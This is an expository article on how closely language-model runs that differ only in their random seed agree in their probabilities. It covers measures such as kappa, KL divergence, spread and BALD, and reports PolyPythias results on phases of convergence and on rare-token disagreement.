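# Consistency of probability judgements across language models trained on the same data

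## What a run is, and which of its probabilities are compared

A language model is a program that computes probabilities for text, and people increasingly read those probabilities as judgements about the world. Because training involves chance, training the same model twice on the same text by the same procedure generally produces two models that give different probabilities for the same question. Consistency here means how close those probabilities are. Machine-learning researchers measure it, and philosophers and statisticians study the older, related question of whether one body of evidence supports only one probability.

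### How a model turns text into probabilities

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far (the context), the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax yields 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To produce text, the program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the network again.

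Training sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine the scores. At each position in the training text, the program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the next token is "all", and about 2.53 if it is "that". The program then changes the weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

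This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. Suppose a context continues with "all" seven times in ten and with "the" three times in ten. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.39. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats this training as density estimation, the statistical problem of fitting a distribution to a sample. If most documents in the corpus credited a book to the wrong author, the loss would be lowest when the model gave that author most of the probability.

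Minimising the loss would in principle remove any disagreement, because models that fitted the source of the data perfectly would all be the same distribution, as Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) point out in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. But Kalai and colleagues note that a perfect fit would take a prohibitive amount of data. Real models fall short of it, and can do so in different ways.

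Developers call this stage pretraining and its product a base model. Fine-tuning is further training of the base model on smaller and more selective data. The textbook account has two steps. Instruction tuning applies the same loss to instructions paired with good responses, and preference alignment trains the model towards responses that people preferred over rejected ones. Current recipes have more stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, lists pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer contexts, followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

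The reward-based stages of training no longer aim to match the frequencies of text, so they change what the model's probabilities represent. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models' probabilities for short answers tracked how often those answers were right, and that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke this match. A result about base models may therefore not hold for the chat models made from them.

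### Runs and seeds

A run is one complete training of a model from its own random start. Computers generate "random" choices from a number called the seed, so the same seed reproduces the same choices and a new seed gives new ones. Consistency here concerns runs that share data, architecture (the layout and size of the network) and recipe (the code and settings, such as the learning rate) but have different seeds.

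Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released the clearest public example, *PolyPythias*. They took five sizes of Pythia, an existing open model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and trained each size nine more times, making ten runs per size with the original. Every run used the same code, settings and corpus (the Pile, a 300-billion-token collection of English documents) and lasted 143,000 steps. The seed changed the starting weights and which texts were grouped into each batch, the set of text that the network processes in one step.

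Even here, "the same data" means only the same documents. The software shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so they are split at different points and have different neighbours in each run.

Such collections are rare because each run costs as much as the first. Van der Wal and colleagues list the earlier ones: 25 runs of BERT, a model that fills gaps in text; ten runs of GPT-2 across two sizes; and ten runs of a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights, for which the intermediate versions have not been published. All of these models are small compared with the ones the public uses.

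Fehlauer and colleagues treat each run as one draw from a probability distribution over possible models. The architecture and training procedure together define this distribution. A single model is a sample of one, so one cannot tell from it how much the draws vary.

### One question, four probabilities

"The model's probability" can refer to several quantities. The textbook's question "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?", followed by "A:" to prompt an answer, illustrates how they differ. The numbers used here are invented.

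The model assigns a **next-token probability** of 0.60 to "Charles" and divides the rest among "Darwin", "The", "It" and thousands of other tokens. Training acts directly on this probability. But it differs from the probability of the answer "Charles Darwin", because "Charles" could also be the start of "Charles Dickens".

By the chain rule, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. If "Charles" has probability 0.60 and "Darwin" has probability 0.95 after it, then "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. Each further token multiplies the total by a number below one, so long answers tend to have lower probabilities than short ones. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean per token, here about 0.75, but the result is not a probability, because the scores of all possible answers need not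 sum to one.

A separate difficulty is that a model can word the same answer in several ways, which splits the answer's probability among them. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. To deal with this, they sample many replies, have another language model sort them by meaning, and calculate the share of replies with each meaning.

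**Probability of an option, renormalised.** A multiple-choice question considers only the listed answers, so each answer's probability is divided by the total for all of them. If the model gives 0.57 to "Charles Darwin" and 0.03 to "Alfred Russel Wallace", the renormalised probability of Darwin is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.03) = 0.95. Fehlauer and colleagues apply this formula to pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) uses a version for yes/no questions that adds up the probabilities of the tokens that spell "yes" and of those that spell "no", divides each sum by their total, and records the total. Without the total, some differences between runs would be lost. A second run that gave 0.19 to Darwin and 0.01 to Wallace would also have a renormalised probability of 0.95 for Darwin, even though it gave each name only a third of the probability that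 the first run did.

**Stated confidence.** When asked how sure it is, the model writes "90%". That number is a token drawn from a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 100, as *ConfTuner* (2025) makes explicit. The same run might put probability 0.5 on "90", 0.3 on "95" and 0.2 on "80". No term in the pretraining loss directly ties the number it writes to the 0.57 it computes for "Charles Darwin".

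Probabilities from the output layer, whether of a token, a text or an option, are computed probabilities, whereas a stated confidence is part of the text the model writes. P(True), a common method that *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes, shows the model its own answer, asks the model to judge it, and takes the probability of the token "True". The result is a computed probability, even though the question is about confidence.

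The choice among these quantities can matter a great deal even when the weights are fixed. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, whether a label applied to a passage and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to one. Their sum was off by 0.293 on average when the probabilities were computed from the first token of the reply, and by 0.122 when the model stated them in writing.

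The text before an answer also affects the probability a model gives it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) rescored answers that five open models had given on four sets of questions, using a length-corrected score and changing the context before each answer. The mean score was .149 after the bare question and .732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. If the prompt varies between two runs, a difference in their scores could easily come from the prompt.

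### Agreement, coherence, calibration, accuracy

*Cross-run agreement* is how close the probabilities from two or more runs are on the same input. If one run assigns Darwin a probability of 0.95 and another assigns 0.93, they agree well on that question by any of the usual measures of distance.

*Coherence* is a property of a single model. A model's probabilities are coherent if together they obey the rules of probability, for example that P(A) and P(not A) sum to one. Li and colleagues give the example of an incoherent system that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim being supported and 0.6 to it being unsupported.

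A model is *calibrated* when its probabilities match how often its claims are true. For example, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 70% are true. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress that calibration is a weak requirement. A model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

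*Accuracy* is success on the questions themselves: the share answered correctly or, for probabilities, how near each one lies to the truth.

Runs can have almost any combination of agreement, coherence and calibration. Two runs that both give 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation agree perfectly, but both are incoherent. If one run gives 0.9 and 0.1 instead, and the other gives 0.4 and 0.6, each is coherent but they disagree. Two runs that both give a probability of 0.9 that Wallace wrote Darwin's book agree on an error. If half the statements in a quiz are true, runs that answer 0.5 to every question are in agreement, coherent and calibrated, but their answers don't help distinguish the true statements from the false ones. Calibrated runs can also differ on a particular claim, because calibration constrains averages over many claims.

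Measurements also show that coherence does not guarantee accuracy. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven frontier models for the probability of an event and, in separate calls, for the probabilities needed to calculate it by the law of total probability. These could be, for example, the probability that a news source is careful, and the probabilities of the event if the source is careful and if it is not. He measured the gap between the direct and calculated answers in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest average gap, 0.08, but its direct answers were 0.34 from the truth. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had gaps of 0.26, but their errors were 0.41 and 0.73, respectively.

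Coherence is still informative about error. Within each model, items with larger gaps also tended to have larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62), partly because two answers that are far apart cannot both be near the truth. A small gap, however, is only weak evidence of accuracy.

During training, runs can become more accurate while agreeing less with one another. Fehlauer and colleagues found a period early in pretraining when every run's loss kept falling while the runs' distributions moved further apart.

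Whether a language model ought to be coherent is disputed. *Are language models rational?* (2024) raises two difficulties. A model that accurately captures incoherent training text should itself be incoherent, and it is unclear what credences, or degrees of belief, would be in a language model. The paper addresses the second by basing credences on next-token probabilities, and concludes that coherence norms apply to some language models but not others. The question of credences affects whether the term "probability judgement" is apt, but we can measure agreement between runs without settling it, because that requires only the numbers the runs produce.

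### Comparisons that do not isolate the run

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday and got three wrong dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Replies from one model can differ even when its underlying probabilities stay the same, because each reply can be a draw from the same distribution. This sampling noise would exist even if training involved no chance, and its size depends on the temperature, the number the scores are divided by before the softmax. In the textbook's four-word example, a temperature of 0.1 raises the leading word's probability from 0.44 to 0.95.

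Collecting more replies reduces sampling noise but not differences due to training. If a run names Darwin in 70% of its replies, two batches of 100 replies from it will often differ by five percentage points or more, so a gap of that size between two runs would not show a difference due to training. With 10,000 replies per batch, the typical difference falls below one point, and a five-point gap between runs would be hard to attribute to sampling. Computed probabilities mostly avoid the problem, because a researcher with access to the output layer can read the 0.70 directly instead of sampling replies. The problem remains for stated confidences and for some commercial services. Jev, a closed model that returns probabilities instead of text, gives slightly different numbers when a request is repeated, so Li and colleagues asked it every question twice to measure the noise.

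Comparing different companies' products fails for another reason. The products differ in training data, architecture, recipe and fine-tuning as well as in their random starts, and sampling adds noise, so nobody can say how much of a disagreement is due to chance in training. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of the same author's dissertation, they got three titles with three dates, none of them correct. The products' vocabularies often differ too, and then a token-by-token comparison is undefined.

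Models that descend from one base raise the opposite problem, because if they agree closely, the shared base could be the reason. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows three separate lines of post-training from one OLMo 3 base model: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation and one that applies reinforcement learning directly. All three share a single pretraining run, with one set of starting weights and one order of data. A base trained from a different seed might have produced a family that agreed just as closely on different judgements.

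## How agreement between two models' probabilities is measured

Two runs that differ only in their seed can show perfect agreement on one measure and a large gap on another. Suppose run A gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on a yes/no question and run B gives it 0.6. "Yes" is the more probable answer in both runs, so a measure that compares only the more probable answers shows perfect agreement, while a measure that compares the probabilities shows a difference of 0.3.

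### Agreement in answers

The crudest measure is the disagreement rate, or churn, which is the share of questions on which two runs' most probable answers differ. Runs A and B both answer "yes", so their disagreement on this question is zero. The rate is easy to interpret and requires neither the probabilities nor the correct answers. But it ignores the gap between their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and it would count 0.51 and 0.49 as a full disagreement.

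The disagreement rate also depends on how accurate the runs are. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, it is at least the difference between the two error rates and at most their sum. Two equally accurate runs can therefore still disagree, on up to 40% of the questions if each gets 80% right, but on no more than 4% if each gets 98% right. One correction in the survey rescales the observed rate so that 0 is the least possible disagreement and 1 is the most. With error rates of 10% and 12%, the limits are 2% and 22%, so an observed disagreement of 12% scores 0.5.

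Cohen's kappa, which began as a measure of agreement between human raters, corrects for chance instead:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching answers, and pₑ is the share that would match if the runs answered independently, each with its own frequencies of "yes" and "no". Suppose that, over 100 questions, run A answers "yes" 90 times, run B answers "yes" 80 times, and their answers match 80 times. Then pₑ is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. If both runs had answered "yes" half the time, pₑ would be 0.5, and the same 80 matches would give a kappa of 0.6.

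A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is undefined for the single question in the example, because two runs that only answer "yes" are expected to match by chance every time, which makes the formula 0/0. The survey recommends measures that control for chance agreement and error rate, but such corrections can't recover the information about confidence that was lost when the probabilities were converted to answers.

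### Distances between probabilities

The mean absolute difference is the average gap between the two runs' probabilities, here 0.30. With more than two options, one version adds the gaps over all the options and halves the total, which again gives (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.30. This measure is easy to interpret, but it treats equal gaps alike regardless of how large the probabilities are. For example, 0.500 and 0.509 differ by 0.009, and so do 0.001 and 0.010, although 0.010 is ten times 0.001.

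The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities by their ratio. For distributions P and Q over the same possible answers y,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y) / Q(y)]

For the two runs, this gives

KL(A‖B) = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.4) = 0.33 bits

KL(B‖A) = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.1) = 0.45 bits

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. In coding theory terms, if answers occurred with run A's probabilities, a code designed for run B's would need 0.33 bits more per answer, on average, than one designed for A's.

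The order matters because KL is largest when the second distribution gives little probability to something that the first makes likely. Run A gives only 0.1 to "no", which has probability 0.4 under run B, so KL(B‖A) is larger than KL(A‖B). The effect is strongest when the second distribution's probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 differ by 0.30 and have a KL of 0.27 bits. Probabilities of 0.699 and 0.999 also differ by 0.30, but the KL from 0.699 to 0.999 is 2.12 bits. A few overconfident predictions can therefore account for most of an average KL.

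Fehlauer and colleagues base their measure of cross-run agreement on KL. For a given context, they compute the KL between two runs' next-token distributions and average it over pairs of runs. They then average over contexts and reverse the sign, and call the result expected convergence:

E[conv] = average over contexts and pairs of runs of −KL(run 1‖run 2)

A value of zero means perfect agreement, and more negative values mean the runs are further apart. KL divergence depends on the order of the two runs, but each pair is equally likely to come up in either order, so the measure averages the two directions. For runs A and B, the result is −(0.33 + 0.45) / 2, or −0.39 bits.

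An average over contexts can hide a large disagreement in one of them. If A and B agreed exactly on 99 other questions, their expected convergence over all 100 would be −0.004 bits. Fehlauer and colleagues therefore also compute conditional convergence, which restricts the average to one class of tokens, such as nouns or rare words.

Earlier work, including that of van der Wal and colleagues, often correlated the runs' predictions. A common version correlates surprisal, a run's loss on a single token. Fehlauer and colleagues object that correlation can be low when runs nearly agree and high when they do not.

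Their example of low correlation is a pair of untrained models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each model gives every token a probability of about 1/50,000, so all surprisals are close to 15.6 bits. The small deviations come from the random starting weights and are unrelated in the two models, so the correlation is near zero even though the two distributions are almost the same.

In the opposite case, two models ignore context and give each word its overall frequency, but at different temperatures. Suppose one gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.25, these become 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Changing the temperature multiplies every log-probability by the same factor and shifts them all by the same amount, so the two models' surprisals are linearly related and their correlation is one. Yet the KL from the original distribution to the sharper one is 0.66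 bits, more than between runs A and B. A high correlation therefore shows that the same tokens are hard for both runs to predict, but their probabilities may still be far apart.

### Spread and BALD

Ten runs form 45 pairs, so with many runs it is convenient to compare each one with a single pooled prediction. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use two kinds of pool. The arithmetic pool averages the probabilities, which gives "yes" 0.75 in the example. The geometric pool averages their logarithms and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For two runs, this amounts to multiplying the probabilities and taking the square root:

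"yes": √(0.9 × 0.6) = 0.735

"no": √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.200

These sum to 0.935, and dividing by that total gives a pooled probability of 0.79 for "yes" and 0.21 for "no".

The spread is the average loss of the runs minus the loss of the geometric pool. If the correct answer is "yes", runs A and B have losses of 0.152 and 0.737 bits, which average 0.444. The pool's loss is 0.347, so the spread is 0.097 bits. If the correct answer is "no", the runs' average loss is 2.322 bits and the pool's loss is 2.225, so the spread is again 0.097 bits.

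The geometric spread equals −log₂ of the total before rescaling, here −log₂ 0.935. That total depends only on the runs' probabilities, so a researcher can compute the spread without an answer key. The spread also equals the average KL divergence from the geometric pool to each run. With the arithmetic pool, however, the reduction in loss depends on the outcome, and is 0.03 bits if the answer is "yes" and 0.32 bits if it is "no".

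BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, takes its name from a method for choosing which examples to label. It uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

BALD is the entropy of the arithmetic pool minus the average entropy of the runs. The pool gives "yes" a probability of 0.75, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. Run A's entropy is 0.469 bits and run B's is 0.971, an average of 0.720, so BALD is 0.091 bits. The subtraction separates disagreement from shared uncertainty. If both runs gave "yes" a probability of 0.5, each would be as uncertain as possible, but BALD would be zero because they agree.

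BALD also equals the average KL divergence from each run to the arithmetic pool. For two runs, this is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the survey describes as a common choice for comparing models because it is symmetric.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that the geometric spread and BALD are nearly equal when predictions are close, because both then depend mainly on the variance of the predictions. They differ widely when runs conflict sharply. If one run gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the spread is 2.33 bits and BALD is 0.92 bits. BALD cannot exceed one bit for two runs, but the spread has no upper limit.

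Both measures give smaller numbers than the KL between the runs because they compare each run with a midpoint, the pool. For small distances, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance, and each run in a pair is half as far from the pool as from the other run. The spread of two runs is therefore about a quarter of their average KL (0.097 against 0.39 bits in the example). Figures from studies that use different measures can't be compared directly without this conversion.

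The number of runs also affects the measured spread. The average of only two runs lies closer to each of them than the average of all possible runs would, so the measured spread is too small. Estimating a variance from a sample has the same bias. With S independent draws, the average squared distance from the sample mean is expected to be (S − 1)/S of the true variance.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore multiply spread and BALD by S/(S − 1), where S is the number of runs. This factor is 2 for two runs and 1.11 for ten. In the example, spread becomes 0.194 bits and BALD becomes 0.183 bits. The correction assumes that predictions are close and that the runs are independent draws from one distribution. Runs that differ only in their seed fit the second assumption well. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not strictly hold for all their ensembles, some of which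 combine models with different recipes.

### Whole texts and bits per byte

Token-level KL, spread and BALD all require distributions over the same list of tokens. Two runs of one recipe meet this requirement because they share a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. But if one model's vocabulary contains "Charles" as a single token and another's contains only "Char" and "les", token-level KL can't be computed directly, because the second model has no next-token probability for "Charles". Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that converting the predictions to probabilities of words or bytes might solve this.

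Another solution is to compare the probabilities of whole texts, which models with different tokenisers can all provide. The KL between two models' distributions over texts is the average difference in log-probability over texts that the first model generates. Computing it directly would require generating texts from every model and scoring them with every other. Oyama and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, avoid this by scoring one fixed set of texts with each model. The resulting list of log-probabilities, one per text, is the model's log-likelihood vector. They estimate the KL between two models as half the variance, across the texts, of the difference between their log-probabilities:

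KL(P, Q) ≈ ½ Var[log P(x) − log Q(x)]

Suppose that on four texts, the first model's log-probability exceeds the second's by 2, 0, −1 and 3 nats. The mean difference is 1, the variance is 2.5, and the estimated KL is 1.25 nats per text.

The KL can be estimated from the variance of the difference in log-probability because each model's probabilities must sum to one. The KL is the average of *d*, the first model's log-probability for a text minus the second's, over texts drawn from the first model. The second model's probability for a text is the first's multiplied by *e* to the power −*d*, so the average of this factor over the same texts must be exactly one. When the differences are small, this is possible only if the average of *d* is about half its variance.

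Unlike KL, the estimate is the same in both directions, but it assumes that both models are close to the distribution the texts came from. Runs A and B are too far apart for it to work well. The formula gives 0.43 bits if "yes" is correct three times in four and 0.21 bits if it is correct nine times in ten, whereas the exact KL values, 0.33 and 0.45 bits, do not depend on how often "yes" is correct. The estimate also misses any difference in log probability that is the same on every text, because a constant difference adds nothing to the variance.

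Oyama and colleagues tested the approximation on 10,000 passages from the Pile. For tokens, they compared it with exact KL values for Llama-2-7b and its chat version and found a correlation of 0.893 across passages. For whole texts, the exact value was too hard to compute, so they compared the approximation with another estimate and found a correlation of 0.904 across pairs drawn from 287 models. These correlations support the ordering of distances more than their size, since they would be just as high if every estimate were twice the true value. Oyama and colleagues report that their token-level version tends to overestimate KL.

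The KL between two models grows with the length of the texts, so it is divided by length. Dividing by the number of tokens works only when the models share a tokeniser, so Oyama and colleagues divide by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter takes one byte. Their passages averaged 972.3 bytes, so a KL of 1,000 nats per passage is 1.028 nats, or 1.484 bits, per byte. Encoding the first model's text with the second model's probabilities would then take, on average, 1.484 more bits per byte than encoding it with the first model's own.

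*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates the entropy of these passages at about 0.71 bits per byte, using the lowest average loss of any model tested. The true entropy can't be higher than this, so a KL divergence of 0.1 bits per byte is at least about 14% of the information in the text.

The choice of texts affects the result. Kishino and colleagues drew a new set of 10,000 passages from the same corpus and found that the KL values between training checkpoints correlated at 0.99 with the old ones, but they did not test passages from other domains. Unusual texts can also distort a variance, so before analysing checkpoints they removed the 300 passages whose log-probabilities jumped most during training, including a meaningless string of repeated symbols.

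Most of the information in a passage also has little to do with judgements about the world. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) comes closer to measuring such judgements by applying the same formula to responses given a prompt. It measures the KL divergence between models' distributions over responses to each prompt and averages it over the same set of prompts for every model. If the prompts were questions, the result would show how much two runs' answers differ, without counting differences in how well the runs predict the questions.

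### The range over competing models

The measures so far compare trained models. Research on *predictive multiplicity* considers every model, trained or not, that would perform about as well as a baseline model, usually the most accurate one. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2020) defines the term as the ability of a prediction problem to admit competing models with conflicting predictions. A competing model is one of the same type as the baseline whose error rate is no more than a chosen tolerance ε above the baseline's. Two training runs that reach nearly the same loss are competitors in a similar sense.

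Marx and colleagues propose two measures. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases for which at least one competing model changes the baseline's prediction. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if a single competing model replaced the baseline. If one of two competitors differs from the baseline only on questions 1 to 10 out of 100, and the other only on questions 11 to 20, ambiguity is 20% and discrepancy is 10%. With two models, a baseline and one competitor, the measures are equal.

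The smallest example from Marx and colleagues shows how much discrepancy and ambiguity can differ. It has 100 data points in four groups of 25, and four linear classifiers that each misclassify a different group. All four are 75% accurate, the best a linear classifier can do here. Any two conflict on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%, but the four never all agree on a point, so ambiguity is 100%. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus ε, and this example reaches that limit. On a dataset for predicting whether defendants would reoffend, they found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions from it for over 17% of people, and that the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

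These definitions concern yes/no predictions, so runs A and B would not conflict under them. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) extends them to probabilities by adding a threshold δ, the smallest difference from the baseline that counts as a conflict. If run A is the baseline, the example is a conflict at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.4. The right threshold depends on the use, since a difference that is harmless in one application may change a patient's treatment in another.

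Watson-Daniels and colleagues define the *viable prediction range* for a single case as the span from the lowest to the highest probability that any competing model assigns to it. If A and B were the only competing models, the range would be 0.6 to 0.9. In one of their examples, two classifiers give the same yes/no answers and perform almost equally well, with losses of 0.41 and 0.42, but one puts a particular case's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40%. The range may include values that no competing model assigns.

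To find the range of probabilities that models with similar performance can give a case, researchers choose a probability, fit the best model whose estimate is at least that far from the baseline's, and check whether its performance is still within the tolerance. They repeat this for a series of probabilities. The method requires a problem, such as logistic regression, where an algorithm can reliably find the best model under a constraint. A language model's loss doesn't allow this, and each new fit would require another complete training run.

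For language models, researchers can therefore only compute the range over the runs they have, which understates the full range. The computed range can only widen as they add runs, and no simple factor like S/(S − 1) corrects for this. The full range, however, would include any model that performs well enough, even one that ordinary training would almost never produce. It describes how far probabilities can differ among such models, whereas spread and expected convergence describe how much probabilities typically change with a new seed.

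## How far next-token probabilities differ between pretraining runs

Two models pretrained identically except for the seed usually reach nearly the same accuracy but answer many individual questions differently. At 410 million weights, their next-token probabilities differ by about 0.1 bits per byte, and this gap shrinks only slowly as models grow. Most of the evidence comes from the PolyPythias. Van der Wal and colleagues completed this set, which has ten runs at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights.

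### Similar scores, different answers

To see whether runs agree on individual questions, van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's multiple-choice answers with those of the seed-0 run of the same size. On two sets of science questions, ARC (Easy) and SciQ, Cohen's kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000. It fell to about 0.5 around step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If each question has four options and the runs choose each option equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of questions, compared with 25% by chance.

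Average scores varied much less. The researchers took four benchmarks on which models of every size beat guessing, and looked for runs whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. They found only two among the fifty and concluded that language modelling is "largely stable", which is a fair description of the averages but not of the individual answers.

Some of this disagreement arises because the models are weak. On four of the eight benchmarks, no model size did better than guessing, and runs that often answer wrongly can disagree more than runs that are nearly always right. A kappa of 0.5 is therefore a poor guide to how much runs of larger models would agree.

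The early peak of 0.7 probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge either. Around step 1,000 the models were only beginning to give non-random answers, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs defaulted to the same wrong answer.

They also compared each run's answers during training with its own final answers. Kappa reached about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed level until step 10,000 and then rose until the end of training. Agreement between runs did not rise with it, so different runs were settling on different final answers.

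### Four phases of training

Kappa compares only the chosen answers. Fehlauer and colleagues compared the probabilities themselves, using five of the ten runs at each size (seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9), which form ten pairs. At 19 checkpoints between step 0 and step 128,000, they computed the KL divergence between the runs' next-token distributions on 4,662 tokens of Pile text that the models had not trained on. The sample is small, equal to little more than two training sequences, but each position allows a comparison over the whole vocabulary. Agreement between the runs rose and fell in four phases.

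Until about step 16, the next-token probabilities barely change. The random starting weights give every run a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is still very small. The runs give fairly similar probabilities because none of them has learned anything yet.

Between steps 16 and 256, the runs' next-token probabilities converge sharply. During this period, each model learns how common each token is in the corpus, regardless of context. The models all train on the same documents, so they learn nearly the same frequencies.

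Between steps 256 and 2,000, the runs' next-token probabilities diverge sharply. The models are starting to use the context, and at first each uses it differently. Even so, loss falls throughout this period for every model size.

Two runs can both improve while their predictions diverge, as an invented example shows. Suppose "yes" is the right continuation of a context nine times in ten, and two runs both start by giving it a probability of 0.5. Each has an average loss of 1 bit, and the KL between them is zero. Later the first run gives "yes" 0.7 and the second gives it 0.95. Their losses have fallen to 0.64 and 0.50 bits, but the KL between them now averages 0.38 bits over the two directions. The loss compares each run with the text, so it can fall for both runs even when one gives "yes" too low a probability and the other gives it too high a probability.

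From about step 2,000 the runs slowly converge again, and larger models do so faster. Runs of the smallest models hardly reconverge. Their agreement levels off, and they finish training about as far apart as they were at step 0, even though each model has become far better at predicting text.

It is unclear why the divergence stops near step 2,000. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it, form at about that time. They tracked these heads indirectly, by measuring how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text when it has the previous 400 tokens instead of the previous 50. They suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, but the evidence is only that the two events happen at about the same time. The learning rate also changes direction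 around then, rising for the first 1,430 steps and then declining, according to Kishino and colleagues. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the initial rise, called warm-up, may affect their results from early in training. It can't be the only influence, because the three smallest model sizes share a learning rate and still differ in how well their runs agree.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that checkpoints like Pythia's cannot be used to measure reliably how disagreement changes with the amount of training data, because the learning rate differs from one checkpoint to the next. They trained small models that predict text one byte at a time, running a complete schedule for each amount of data, with the learning rate falling at the end. Beyond about 25 bytes of training text per weight, more data changed the spread between runs very little. Some of the slow reconvergence in Pythia's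 last phase may therefore come from smaller updates as the learning rate falls, and not from the additional text. The byte-level models have at most 170 million weights, so it remains open whether more data would matter for larger ones.

The KL results also cast doubt on the early peak in kappa. At step 1,000, when the runs' multiple-choice answers agreed most, their next-token distributions were already moving apart quickly. One would expect this if the runs shared a default answer while their probabilities diverged.

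Fehlauer and colleagues looked for the same phases in two other settings. The first was BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not. They compared the runs' probabilities for the two sentences, renormalised within each pair, and found broadly the same pattern. The phases therefore also appear when the distribution covers two options instead of a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The second was MultiBERT, a set of repeated runs of the gap-filling model BERT. These runs also diverged and then slowly reconverged, but the two earliest phases would not be visible because no checkpoints were saved between the start and step 20,000.

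### Where the disagreement lies

To find where the runs differ most, Fehlauer and colleagues grouped positions by the token that actually came next, then compared the runs' full distributions within each group.

Agreement between runs depended heavily on how common the next token was. For common tokens, agreement fell only early in the divergence phase and stayed fairly high. The runs diverged sharply on rare tokens and ended training further apart than they were at step 0.

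The runs also agreed more closely when the next word was a function word, such as "the", "can", a pronoun or a preposition, than when it was a noun, verb or adjective. In the model with 410 million weights, the distributions before nouns were at least about as far apart at the end of training as at the start, whether the noun was singular, plural or a proper name. The runs converged more before verbs, especially base forms and the past tense. Function words are also common, so frequency alone might have explained the contrast, but a regression that included frequency, part of speech and model size together supported both findings.

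Agreement between runs varied less regularly with how predictable the next token was. Runs agreed strongly where the trained model gave the token a probability close to 1. But agreement was about the same for all losses from 1 bit (a probability of one half) to more than 8 bits (a probability below 1 in 256). In a list of sample tokens, runs agreed most closely at word endings such as "ptions" and "ied". The KL at "LEY", a fragment in capitals, was more than 200 times as large as at "ptions".

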